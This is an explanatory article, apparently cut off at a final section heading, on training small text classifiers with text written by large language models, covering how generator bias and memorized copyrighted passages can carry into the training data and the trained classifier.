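# Training small classifiers on text written by large language models: transfer of bias and of copyrighted passages

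## How a small classifier is trained on text written by a large model

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with email, and outputs only a label or a score. Developers usually build one by collecting real texts, paying people to label them, and fitting a model to the labeled texts. A cheaper method, now common, is to have a large language model, the *generator*, write the training examples and then train a much smaller model on this *synthetic text*.

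*Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (Halterman 2025, *Political Analysis*) compares the cost of two ways to score 1.1 million sentences from party manifestos for populism. Sending every sentence to a commercial model would have cost about $5,500, while having a commercial model write the training examples for a small classifier cost about $2. The small classifier also runs on the researcher's own hardware and does not change when a vendor retires a model.

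Text written by a large model can carry both bias and copyrighted passages. *Bias transfer* occurs when a systematic skew in the generator's writing, for example in how it portrays a group of people, appears in the trained model because of the generator's text or labels. Copyrighted passages can enter the text through *memorization*, a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training data word for word or nearly so. *Copyright contamination* is the presence of protected passages in synthetic text or in a model trained on it. A classifier cannot output text, so contamination of a classifier can only mean traces of those passages in its weights.

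### The procedure

1. The developer writes at least one prompt for each category and runs it many times. Running an identical prompt over and over tends to give near-duplicates. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, a survey, describe a common remedy: ask the generator for a list of topics first, then for one example on each topic. In the work they review, this gave the most varied datasets and often the best classifiers when no real text was available.
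2. Each output takes its label from the prompt that produced it. If the prompt asked for a populist statement, the statement counts as populist, and usually nobody checks every one.
3. The developer *fine-tunes* a small model on the labelled examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The starting point is often a relative of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards.
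4. The developer discards the synthetic text.
5. The classifier goes to work on real documents.

Step 1 leaves more room for control than it may seem. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. Halterman points out that this leaves three things to adjust. A researcher can change the preceding tokens, which is prompting. A researcher can retrain the generator's weights on text of the desired kind, which Halterman calls adaptation. Or a researcher can change how the draw works, for instance through the *temperature* $T$ in

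$$p(w_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$. Low temperatures give safe, repetitive text, and high ones give varied text that may stop making sense.

The procedure is a loose form of *distillation*, which means training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In the stricter form, the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Mozilla's *Under the hood*, a post about tab grouping in the Firefox browser, describes training a small title-writing model this way, on the token probabilities of a larger one. A classifier trained on synthetic text gets only finished sentences labelled with a category, which carry less information from the teacher. Halterman nonetheless calls this distillation when synthetic text makes up the whole training set, and *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*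 (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether it works as distillation across many languages.

### What the classifier learns, and where it has to work

Write $x$ for a text and $y$ for its category. Real documents and their correct labels follow some distribution $p_{\text{real}}(x, y)$. Synthetic examples follow another, $p_{\text{gen}}(x, y)$, which depends on the generator, the prompts and the sampling settings. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log \hat{p}(y \mid x; \theta)$, a penalty for giving low probability to the label in the training set. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, spell out what follows. As the number of synthetic examples grows,

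$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i; \theta) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{gen}}}\!\left[-\log \hat{p}(y \mid x; \theta)\right],$$

and the best possible score goes to a classifier that reproduces $p_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)$. The developer wanted $p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x)$. More synthetic data brings the classifier closer to the first of these, and does nothing about the distance between the two.

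Taking labels from prompts gives the problem a particular shape. With real documents the text exists first and somebody then judges it. Here the category comes first and the generator writes a text to fit, so by Bayes' rule

$$p_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x \mid y)\,p_{\text{gen}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{gen}}(x \mid y')\,p_{\text{gen}}(y')}.$$

The term $p_{\text{gen}}(y)$ is the mix of categories that the developer requested. The term $p_{\text{gen}}(x \mid y)$ can cause problems, because any regular difference between the generator's responses to different prompts becomes evidence about the label. For example, if a generator is asked for angry and polite customer letters and signs most of the angry ones with foreign names, the name predicts the category even though nobody labelled the names.

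The mismatch's effect on ordinary accuracy varies by task. Kuo and colleagues compared BERT-sized models trained on more than 3,000 generated examples with models trained on 200–400 real ones. The models trained on generated data did worse on two benchmarks, financial text and paraphrase pairs, and better on a third, irony in tweets. For the financial benchmark, they also estimated how much uncertainty about the label remains once the text is known, and got 0.04 for real examples and 0.23 for generated ones. They interpret the higher number as a sign of diversity, but texts that do not match the prompt's label would also raise it.

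Their remedy is to multiply each example's penalty by an estimate of $p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) / p_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)$, using a second model fitted to the few hundred real examples. This corrects only the labels, because the derivation assumes that good prompting has already made the texts realistic, $p_{\text{gen}}(x) \approx p_{\text{real}}(x)$. That assumption is in doubt when the concern is skewed content. Reweighting also cannot supply a kind of document that the generator never wrote.

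The gap also matters for testing. Anthropic, working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, built a classifier that flags conversations about developing nuclear weapons and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. On real traffic, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic attributes this to the synthetic prompts being clear cases, while real conversations often fall between harmful and harmless. A good score on held-out synthetic text is therefore weak evidence of performance on $p_{\text{real}}$, whatever data the classifier was trained on.

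### Writing new examples and labelling real ones

A large model can also label existing documents. Like generating text, this is often called "training on LLM data", but the texts come from $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ and only the labels come from the large model, so the training pairs follow $p_{\text{real}}(x)\,p_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)$. If the large model misjudges one group's writing, the small model can learn the same error. But the large model writes none of the training text, so no memorized passage can enter through its output.

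Climate Policy Radar, an organization that makes climate laws and policies searchable, used the labelling approach for a classifier that went live by January 2026 (Dutia, 2026). Policy experts refined a prompt until GPT-5 could recognize mentions of a "finance flow" (a transfer of money, rather than a sum held). Dutia then used that prompt to produce 5,500 training examples, apparently by labelling passages from real documents, and fine-tuned a BERT-type model roughly four orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-5 on them. On 446 test passages, the small model reached an F1 score of 0.828, against 0.846 for GPT-5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that do mention a finance flow) and recall (the share of passages mentioning a finance flow that the model flags).

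The two models' overall scores were nearly tied, but GPT-5 had a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.793, while the student had a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.872. The student missed fewer true cases than its teacher, but the share of its positive labels that were wrong was more than twice as large, so it had clearly not copied the teacher's judgements one for one. Similar overall scores are therefore little evidence of which errors passed from one model to the other. Dutia expects the next topics, on climate justice, to be harder, partly because of biases in the large models.

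Labelling is often the safer option, but it becomes impractical when the category is rare. Halterman (2023), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, the preprint of the *Political Analysis* study, calculates that if 0.5% of news stories describe police violence, a researcher must go through about 20,000 randomly chosen stories to find 100 that do. A generator can write 100 on request. Developers can also combine the two methods. OpenAI trained its Privacy Filter, which marks personal data in text, on public text with some model-assisted labels and on newly generated examples. An account of what such a model inherited has to consider both the labels and the generated text.

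### Halterman's three tests

Halterman tried synthetic text on three problems in political science, and they differ enough to show where the method is strong.

The first concerned police conduct during the 2002 communal violence in the Indian state of Gujarat. Trained annotators had labelled all 21,391 sentences in his 1,257 articles from the *Times of India*, and 0.45% of the sentences describe an arrest. He wrote two to six headlines for each type of event, had the model GPT-2 continue them into about 1,600 news stories, and gave each story the label of its headline.

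Before training, Halterman checked whether the synthetic stories covered the same topics as the real articles. He computed an *embedding* of each text, which is a list of numbers that represents the text, such that texts with similar meanings lie close together. He then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them on one chart. Two regions contained only real articles, about party politics in one and a disputed temple site in the other. Both topics are central to the politics of the violence, but headlines about police had not produced stories about them. He wrote new prompts to fill the gaps.

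This check takes little effort and needs only a sample of unlabeled real documents. It is coarse, though, because two dimensions keep only the broadest differences between texts, which are mostly differences of topic. Synthetic stories could cover the whole chart and still describe Hindus and Muslims in systematically different terms. The check also covers only $p(x)$, the distribution of texts, and not $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given a text.

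For each event type, Halterman then fitted a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on the embeddings. Combining synthetic stories with 100–500 hand-labelled ones gave better results than using 1,000 hand-labelled stories alone. Adding synthetic stories to all 1,000 hand-labelled ones helped only a little, and synthetic stories alone gave worse results than the mixture. He estimates that labelling another 500 sentences would take 3.3 to 5 hours, so synthetic text reduced the labour for this task only modestly.

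In a GPT-3.5 study cited by Nadăs and colleagues, generated examples helped most when real ones were scarce. Adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones raised scores by 3 to 26 percentage points, depending on the task. With 1,000 real examples, the gain was under 5 points and sometimes zero. Diabolocom, a company that sells contact-centre software, reports that a 110-million-parameter classifier trained without any human examples often matched or beat models trained on real ones, but this is a weak test because those models had at most eight examples per category.

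The populism classifier was the harder test because it had no hand-labelled training data. Halterman prompted GPT-3.5 for statements that a populist party might make, varying the prompt across 27 European countries and 22 languages, and collected 5,357 populist sentences. For contrast, he generated 36,509 other sentences, some from descriptions of ordinary policy positions and others from ten prompts that asked for criticism of rival parties and current policy. He included the criticism because earlier measures of populism had tended to count plain opposition to the government as populism. He then fine-tuned a multilingual sentence model on the two sets, assuming that every sentence matched its prompt.

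On 450 hand-labelled English statements from real manifestos, the classifier scored 0.87 in accuracy and 0.76 in macro F1. Macro F1 averages the categories' F1 scores with equal weight. It is more informative than accuracy when most sentences are not populist, because a classifier that never predicts "populist" can still have high accuracy. In the preprint, Halterman reports higher scores on held-out synthetic text, 0.93 and 0.85. A drop from synthetic to real text is expected from the formal argument, but the preprint names GPT-3 as the generator and the published article names GPT-3.5, so the two pairs of scores may not describe the same classifier. Halterman had no labelled sentences in other languages and did not test the classifier in those languages.

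A comparison on easier categories supports the method more directly. For the ten most common policy topics in the manifestos, Halterman trained one classifier on 1,136 synthetic statements and another on 1,136 real ones, then tested both on real text labeled by experts. The classifier trained on synthetic statements did almost as well as the other on every topic.

Halterman's populism classifier suggests how closely $p_{\text{gen}}$ can follow the prompt. As evidence that the classifier works, Halterman lists the three sentences it scored highest in the manifestos of the UK Independence Party. One is "Politics is corrupted by self-interest and big business", and another mentions cronyism. According to the preprint, one of his two prompts for the generator said that a populist party "believes that politics is corrupted by self-interested elites", and also named cronyism and big business. Three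 sentences are too few to tell whether the prompt was just a good description of how such parties talk, or whether the generator repeated the prompt's language and the classifier learned it. In the second case, the classifier would be weaker on populist language that the prompt's author had not thought of.

In the third test Halterman labelled the synthetic text itself by hand. He adapted GPT-2 on about 20,000 real tweets about the war in Ukraine, generated new ones, and marked the names of weapons in them to train a model that finds such names. (This model tags words within a text, so it is not strictly a classifier.) To choose the sampling settings, he trained a detector to tell real tweets from synthetic ones and kept the settings that gave it the lowest accuracy. Across 56 settings its accuracy ranged from 0.99 down to 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. Matching 200 real tweets took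 300 synthetic ones with unselected settings and 200 with the best settings. Even then the detector did better than chance, and Halterman concludes that an extra labelled synthetic tweet is worth less than an extra real one.

Halterman's generators are old. GPT-2, which he calls "relatively old", dates from 2019, and GPT-3.5 is also several generations behind. He used small open models where he could, partly to show that they suffice. Prompting, adaptation and sampling work the same way on newer models, but his accuracy figures and coverage gaps don't indicate what a current generator would produce.

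### A deployed example

Roblox, an online gaming platform whose users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, runs a classifier that detects attempts to ask for or share personal information. Roblox (2025) says it introduced the classifier in late 2024, and it released the model openly in November 2025. The developers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual relative of BERT, on human-labelled chat and AI-written chat lines. They built the prompts for the AI-written lines from variables such as the type of personal information, the user's persona, the language and example lines. Roblox does not name the generator or say what share of the training text was synthetic.

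The synthetic text was added to reduce bias. Most real requests on the platform are for accounts on popular social media, so a classifier trained only on real chat could miss rarer requests, such as those for email addresses. Real data has skews too, and a developer who knows about one can have a large model write text to offset it, but this doesn't correct skews that nobody has noticed.

Roblox's model reached an F1 score of 94% on more than 47,000 samples of the platform's own chat. On a public dataset of a different kind it scored 45%, which was still far above most of its competitors. For version 2, Roblox expanded the synthetic data from 17 languages to 189. Synthetic text was the easiest part of the training set to expand, but it is also the hardest to check by eye, because few developers could find native speakers of so many languages.

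Some deployed models have less capacity to pick up bias or copyrighted passages from their training data. Firefox suggests which browser tabs belong together using a logistic regression that Mozilla tuned on data generated with an OpenAI model. The regression combines a few similarity scores and has only a handful of weights. It could conceivably learn to give page titles slightly too much or too little importance, but it cannot store a paragraph of a novel. XLM-RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, and experiments could test whether it picks up either bias or passages.

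### Cautions and proposed safeguards

Halterman warns briefly that synthetic text will reproduce the societal biases in the generator's training data. In the preprint, he advises researchers to verify that their classifiers do not rely on group stereotypes, and suggests prompts that break the link between a group and a stereotyped trait. He reports no such check on his own classifiers in the published article.

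His concern about copyright is that developers trained the generators on unlicensed, copyrighted text. Whether that was fair use was an open question when he wrote. He raises the possibility of using small generators trained only on public domain text. He does not discuss protected passages appearing in the output, and he suggests using synthetic text to make a "copyright-free benchmark dataset", which would work only if the generator copied nothing. His closest comment on memorization is a privacy warning in the preprint that an adapted generator may have learned the names of real people from the text it was adapted on, and may repeat them.

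His advice to discard synthetic text after training has a different motive. The text's factual content is imaginary, so nobody should draw conclusions about the world from it. In the same article, he also recommends publishing synthetic training data so that others can reproduce the results. "Discard" therefore means keeping the text out of the analysis, not necessarily deleting the file.

Developers and researchers can choose from three kinds of safeguard. A *bias audit* measures how a dataset's content or a classifier's errors differ between groups of people. A *plagiarism check* searches synthetic text for passages that match or closely paraphrase existing works. *Limits on use* restrict what people may do with the generated text, for example by forbidding publication and allowing only training.

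## What inspection of generated text finds: skewed content and copied passages

Before training on synthetic text, a developer can check it for skew by counting the places and people it mentions, and for copying by searching the web for its sentences. Halterman's chart of topics was a quick check of this kind, and other researchers have gone into much more detail. The most thorough studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are out of date. Work on models from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of which patterns have lasted.

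### Plain prompts and varied prompts

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of asking GPT-3.5 for training examples. The plain prompt names only the category, for example a *New York Times* story about the federal budget. The varied prompt, called AttrPrompt, also sets a subtopic, length, writing style and continent for the story. A script picks these at random for each request. With ten subtopics, two lengths, five styles and six continents, a news category has 600 possible prompts. ChatGPT proposed the attributes and their values, and the researchers kept the ones that suited the task.

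*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* compares news stories generated from plain prompts with stories generated by AttrPrompt, whose prompts specified a continent. Each method produced about 9,000 stories, to match the number of real articles available. A classifier trained on the AttrPrompt stories to recognize continents placed 68.01% of the plain-prompt stories in North America and 0.69%, or about 62 stories, in Africa.

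Those figures are less precise than they look. When Yu and colleagues labelled 100 plain-prompt stories by hand, the model's labels matched theirs for 82%, against 95–96% for AttrPrompt stories and real articles. Many plain-prompt stories mention no identifiable place, but the model had to assign them a continent anyway. The 18% error rate is far larger than Africa's share. The lean toward North America is reliable, though, because the hand labels show it too.

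The real articles are skewed the same way, as one would expect of an American newspaper. AttrPrompt spreads its stories fairly evenly over six continents, so its distribution is less realistic. An even spread suits a classifier that will work on news from everywhere better than one that will only sort *New York Times* articles.

Totals can also hide skew within a category. Real tennis articles are set in North America far more often than in Oceania, while in the plain-prompt tennis stories the reverse is true, perhaps because of the Australian Open. The totals don't show this reversal, but a classifier learns from such differences between categories.

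### How a group's name becomes evidence of toxicity

A skew gives the classifier evidence about the label only if it differs between categories, as with the foreign names on the angry customer letters. If two-thirds of the stories in each of the 26 news categories took place in North America, a mention of Chicago would not favour any category. The classifier might still be less accurate on African news, because it would have few African examples to learn from.

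Suppose a developer asks for 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments, and the generator names a particular religious group in 40% of the toxic ones and 5% of the non-toxic ones. That makes 2,000 toxic comments with the name and 250 non-toxic ones, so

$$p_{\text{gen}}(\text{toxic} \mid \text{named}) = \frac{2000}{2000 + 250} \approx 0.89.$$

Among the comments without the name, 3,000 of 7,750 are toxic, or 39%. In terms of odds, the presence of the name multiplies the odds of toxicity by

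$$\frac{2000/250}{3000/4750} \approx 12.7.$$

Suppose the other words in a harmless festival announcement give it a 5% chance of being toxic (odds of 1 to 19). If the classifier counts the name as independent evidence, the odds rise to 12.7 to 19 and the probability to 40%. An announcement that started at 8% would end above 50%, and a filter with a 50% threshold would remove it.

Every label in this example is correct, so checking the labels would not uncover the problem. Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias* describes the same problem in comments written by people. The developers had audited the labels. Most of the comments that named a race, religion or gender really were toxic, so the model learned to associate such mentions with toxicity, and users then found it flagging harmless comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) uses comments from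 Wikipedia's discussion pages to show how imbalances in training data can lead to such errors.

The factor of 12.7 measures how strongly the name indicates the category in the text, but a fine-tuned classifier may rely on the name less than this suggests. If the generated toxic comments are all crude, their insults already separate the two categories, and using the name hardly improves the training score. If the comments are subtle, the name may be one of the best clues available. Counting names cannot show how much the classifier relies on them.

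The 40% and 5% are invented, but related figures have been measured. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports how people judged posts from ToxiGen, a large set of machine-written statements about minority groups. They rated 48.1% of the posts about Black people toxic, and 33.3% of those about Jewish people. The odds ratio is about 1.9, far smaller than in the example. However, every post concerns some group, so the figures don't show how posts that name a group compare with posts that name none.

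AttrPrompt suggests a fix. A script can draw the group for each prompt from one list, with the same probabilities for toxic and non-toxic requests. If the generator complies, the group's name no longer helps a classifier predict the label. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with requests that specified an attribute. In a hand check of AttrPrompt stories, 96% were set in the location given in the prompt. The developer still has to know which attribute to balance, and equal counts don't measure how a group is portrayed. A group could appear equally often in the business and crime categories of a news dataset, but as owners in one and suspects in the other.

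### Groups in stories by recent models

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model chose everything else. Three other language models then read each story and recorded the character's remaining traits. For a fixed trait $a$ and a trait $b$ that the model added, the researchers computed

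$$\text{Lift}(a, b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)},$$

and kept the pairs that were statistically significant with a lift of at least 2.

This gave 1,580 associations, and 247 people in the UK rated them for harm. Many are innocent, such as old people being retired, but the raters considered about 15% harmful. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 put Jewish characters in finance.

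Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Recent models answer nearly every question correctly on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so a good score is weak evidence that the text a generator writes is unbiased. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, so mixing the output of several generators would leave many of them in place.

These numbers have two limitations. Lift compares a model's stories only with its other stories, so some of the associations may match real-world frequencies. The threshold also misses some associations, such as the one between the name and the toxic label in the toxicity example, where the lift is only $0.89/0.5 \approx 1.8$.

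Prompts that asked for diverse and inclusive characters had little effect, while prompts that forbade stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations. Roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages tested, so a developer who inspects only the English part of a multilingual dataset can miss them. This is a concern for projects like Roblox's, which has synthetic text in 189 languages.

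Other recent work finds similar leanings when a prompt leaves details open. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), language models invented people based only on answers to a personality test, and those people were mostly young, educated, white, Western and heterosexual. *Location Not Found* (2026) reports that when a question names no country, models often answer as if it were about the United States, especially on government and language, and much less on leisure and culture. So the American lean that Yu and colleagues found was probably not unique to GPT-3.5, though answering questions is a different task from writing training examples.

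### Narrow text, and why subjective categories suffer

Generated text also tends to be less varied than real text. Yu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of pairs of texts from the same category, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They also trained a BERT classifier on each dataset and tested it on real text.

| Dataset | Similarity: real text | Plain prompts | AttrPrompt | Accuracy after training on real text | Plain prompts | AttrPrompt |
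|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 83.8% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 82.2% | 57.3% | 66.1% |
| Reddit posts | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 84.2% | 53.5% | 63.3% |
| StackExchange posts | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 67.6% | 42.9% | 49.0% |

Varying the prompts raised accuracy on all four datasets, but it came close to the accuracy from real text only on news. AttrPrompt spread the news stories over more subjects and places but hardly increased their vocabulary. The real news articles contain 70,800 different words, the plain-prompt stories 20,600 and the AttrPrompt stories 21,400.

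Raising the sampling temperature is an easier way to get varied text, but it helped very little here. Doubling it from 1 to 2 raised the accuracy of the plain-prompt news classifier from 76.0% to 76.6%. Holding an attribute at one value usually lowered accuracy. When Yu and colleagues combined the best-performing value of every attribute in one prompt, the resulting classifier did significantly worse than one trained on random combinations.

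In the reported results, AttrPrompt made news stories within a category less alike but made stories from different categories more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.10 to 0.16. A plausible reason is that all categories now share the same continents and styles. This bears on bias because a classifier has fewer incidental clues to learn from when texts share such features.

Newer generators still produce less varied text than people do. *BiasGRPO* (2026) compares text by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet with 10,000 online comments by people, using a score that estimates how many distinct clusters of meaning a collection holds. The comments scored 174 and the generated text 127, even though the prompts had asked for variety. *Privasis* (2026) reports an effect like AttrPrompt's in synthetic personal records. When the prompts did not include randomly chosen record types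 and formats, the records became much more alike, even though a separate step to encourage diversity was still running.

Generated fiction differs sharply from human fiction. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from prompts based on 10,272 published short stories. A small classifier distinguished the models' stories from the human ones with a macro F1 of 99.9%. A classifier that used only narrative choices, without information about style, still reached 93.2%. The generated stories tended to explain their themes and follow one tidy plot, and they resembled each other more than the human stories did. The reweighting method of Kuo and colleagues assumes that good prompting has already made synthetic texts realistic, which is false for long fiction at least.

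Lack of variety hurts some tasks more than others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested GPT-3.5 on ten tasks. They had 54 crowd workers compare the tasks in pairs and say which was more objective. For each task, they trained one BERT classifier on real examples and another on an equal number of generated ones. On the four most objective tasks (news topics, relations between entities, film reviews and spam), macro F1 was 3 to 6 points lower with generated text. On the other six, it was 27 points lower on average, and 41 points lower for humour detection.

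Li and colleagues looked for a reason in the training texts by measuring how far each one lay from its nearest neighbour, a distance that is small when a dataset has many near-repeats. Generated text was less varied than real text overall, and the gap was larger on subjective tasks. They suggest that people express humour or sarcasm in many more ways than the generator produced. Their other explanation is that the "correct" label in a subjective task's test data is usually the majority vote of a particular group of annotators, and the generator has no information about how that group would vote. More varied text would help with the first problem but not with this one.

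Subjectivity is probably not the only cause. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues had crowd workers label texts from each task. On humour, the workers agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the classifier trained on real text scored 97%. It could hardly do so if the labels were only a matter of taste, so the humorous and ordinary texts in this benchmark most likely differ in some conspicuous way, such as their source, that the generator could not infer from a request for something funny. Consistent with this, including a few real examples in the prompts reduced the loss on humour from 41 points to 10.

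The generated text also did badly on sentiment in financial news, where the workers agreed no more often than chance. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked specialist knowledge, so some of what they call subjectivity may just be difficulty, or unfamiliarity with how a benchmark was put together. Either way, a few real examples are worth including in the prompt. With them, the classifier for irony in tweets beat the one trained on real text by 9 points.

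### How much of the text already exists online

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examines how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them copy. The researchers gave then-current models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 families 3,696 benign prompts for 15 writing tasks, including short stories, film reviews, recommendation letters, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. The makers of these models do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched for matching text in a 10-terabyte sample of the public web collected up to March 2022.

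For every character in an output, their program finds the longest string around it that appears word for word in the web sample, and discounts anything the prompt already contained. Call the length of that string $L_i$. The *overlap rate* of a text with $n$ characters is the share of characters that lie in matches of at least 50 characters:

$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[L_i \geq 50].$$

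Average overlap rates ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 logged conversations between real users and older chatbots. The web sample lacks newer and private material, so the search may have missed some matches with the models' training data.

Expository texts, which explain or inform, had at least three times as much overlap as creative ones, and for some models ten times as much. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap. Half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts contained no 50-character match.

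Aerni and colleagues needed a human baseline because people also repeat existing phrases. They took stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended. The median human text in each of the three groups had an overlap rate of zero, but the mean for reviews was above 7%. The researchers looked up the 135 reviews that overlapped by 80% or more and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews on other sites. A developer who collects real reviews to avoid copied text will therefore still collect some.

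Higher overlap in model text than in human text does not prove memorization, because a model might simply write in clichés. A better test had models write news articles about events that their training data covered and events that happened later. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which is hard to explain by style alone.

About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of at least 100 characters, and only about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Many of the longest matches were code or configuration files, but Claude 3 Opus also reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

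Changing the temperature had almost no effect. An instruction to write completely original text cut the Llama models' overlap rate from about 16% to about 6%. Even then, models occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters.

### What this means for 10,000 training examples

At those rates, about 250 of 10,000 generated texts would contain a match of 100 characters or more. On average, one would contain a 1,000-character match, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%. If the texts average 500 characters, between 350,000 and 750,000 of the set's 5 million characters would lie in matches of 50 characters or more.

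This estimate is too high for most classifiers, since training examples tend to be short. Aerni and colleagues asked for whole articles, stories and letters, whereas the news stories in AttrPrompt have at most about 150 words, or some 900 characters, which is too short to contain a 1,000-character match. Halterman's populist sentences are shorter still, and even a 100-character match would take up most of an ordinary sentence. Copying also varies by genre, so ten thousand encyclopedia-style paragraphs would probably contain more copied text than average, and ten thousand lines of invented chat would probably contain less.

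### Why a 50-character match need not be protected

Fifty characters is about eight or nine words. Some matches of that length are distinctive. Aerni and colleagues found GPT-4o's phrase "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f" on only a handful of web pages. Other matches are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from a Llama model.

As Russell and colleagues note, US copyright law requires at least a minimal degree of originality, and a stock phrase doesn't have it. Copyright doesn't protect facts either, so a short string that states a fact in the obvious words is also unlikely to be protected. A match may also come from a work that is out of copyright, or from one that anyone may reuse on certain conditions, like a Wikipedia article.

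The match may be a coincidence. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the training data of several models for sentences they knew were not in it. They still found partial matches, the longest of which averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens per sentence and in one case reached 49. Fifty characters is roughly 12 to 17 tokens, well within the range where coincidence is possible.

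The 7–15% figure is therefore best read as a measure of how unoriginal the text is, since it counts both memorized passages and common phrases. The rates for 100 and 1,000 characters come closer to measuring memorization. None of the three rates counts close paraphrases or translations, although either may infringe copyright.

### Copying by models of 2025 and 2026

Barmina and colleagues could check for copied passages more strictly than Aerni and colleagues because they chose models with fully published training data. They tested OLMo 3, which has 32 billion parameters and learned mostly from web pages, and two smaller models trained largely on openly licensed text. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. When prompted with an everyday sentence, the models produced such a match in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs, which would be 40 to 90 texts in a set of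 10,000. When the prompts were designed to extract training text, 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained a match.

Much of the text the models copied had little value. When they were prompted with everyday sentences, the longest matches included Bible passages and reading exercises. When they were prompted with an academic sentence, they often produced an open-access licence notice. At most 0.03% of the outputs were both long and copied in full.

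Prompts that resembled the training data more closely led to more copying. Sentences from similar but unseen sources produced long matches in 1.4% to 2.8% of outputs, more than everyday sentences did for every model and dataset tested. Developers of synthetic text usually try to make prompts resemble real documents as closely as possible, which helps accuracy but may also increase copying.

Discarding a few bad prompts would not solve the problem either. The researchers drew ten outputs for each everyday sentence, and between 3.3% and 7.2% of the sentences produced a long match at least once. That is not far below the share expected if matches were distributed randomly across prompts.

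All of these were *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Commercial generators have had that training, which seems to reduce copying. *ParaPO* (2025) reports that instruction training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of verbatim copying from 16.0 to 1.8 for books and from 33.4 to 22.1 for web text. Barmina and colleagues warn that it could either increase or reduce copying in other models. *Mimir* (2026), which follows their method, reports only two matches of 50 tokens or more from 1,000 ordinary prompts. But Mimir has fewer than 2 billion parameters, and small models generally memorize less, so this result is weak evidence about the large models that developers use as generators.

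*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) covers the newest commercial models. GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-6-sol and other models each received the title and abstract of a real research paper and wrote their own paper from them. The generated papers did not reproduce the originals, even though some of the originals date from 2019 and were probably in the training data. The shared strings were mainly references, titles and one widely reported table of statistics. The comparison checked only for copying from the paper behind each prompt, so it would have missed a sentence taken from any other paper. None of these studies computed an overlap rate for a current commercial generator, so there is no newer figure to compare directly with the 7–15% from 2024.

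Researchers have recovered long passages of books from commercial models, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a near-exact copy of an entire novel from an open-weight model. Some generators evidently contain protected text, even if ordinary requests for training examples rarely produce much of it.

Searching the synthetic text cannot show what a classifier will learn from it. A developer who finds a copied sentence in 250 of 10,000 training examples still does not know whether the classifier's weights retain any of those sentences. Nor can the developer tell from the 40% and the 5% in the toxicity example how much weight a trained classifier would put on the group's name. Answering either question requires training a model and testing it.

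## Controlled experiments on whether bias reaches the trained model

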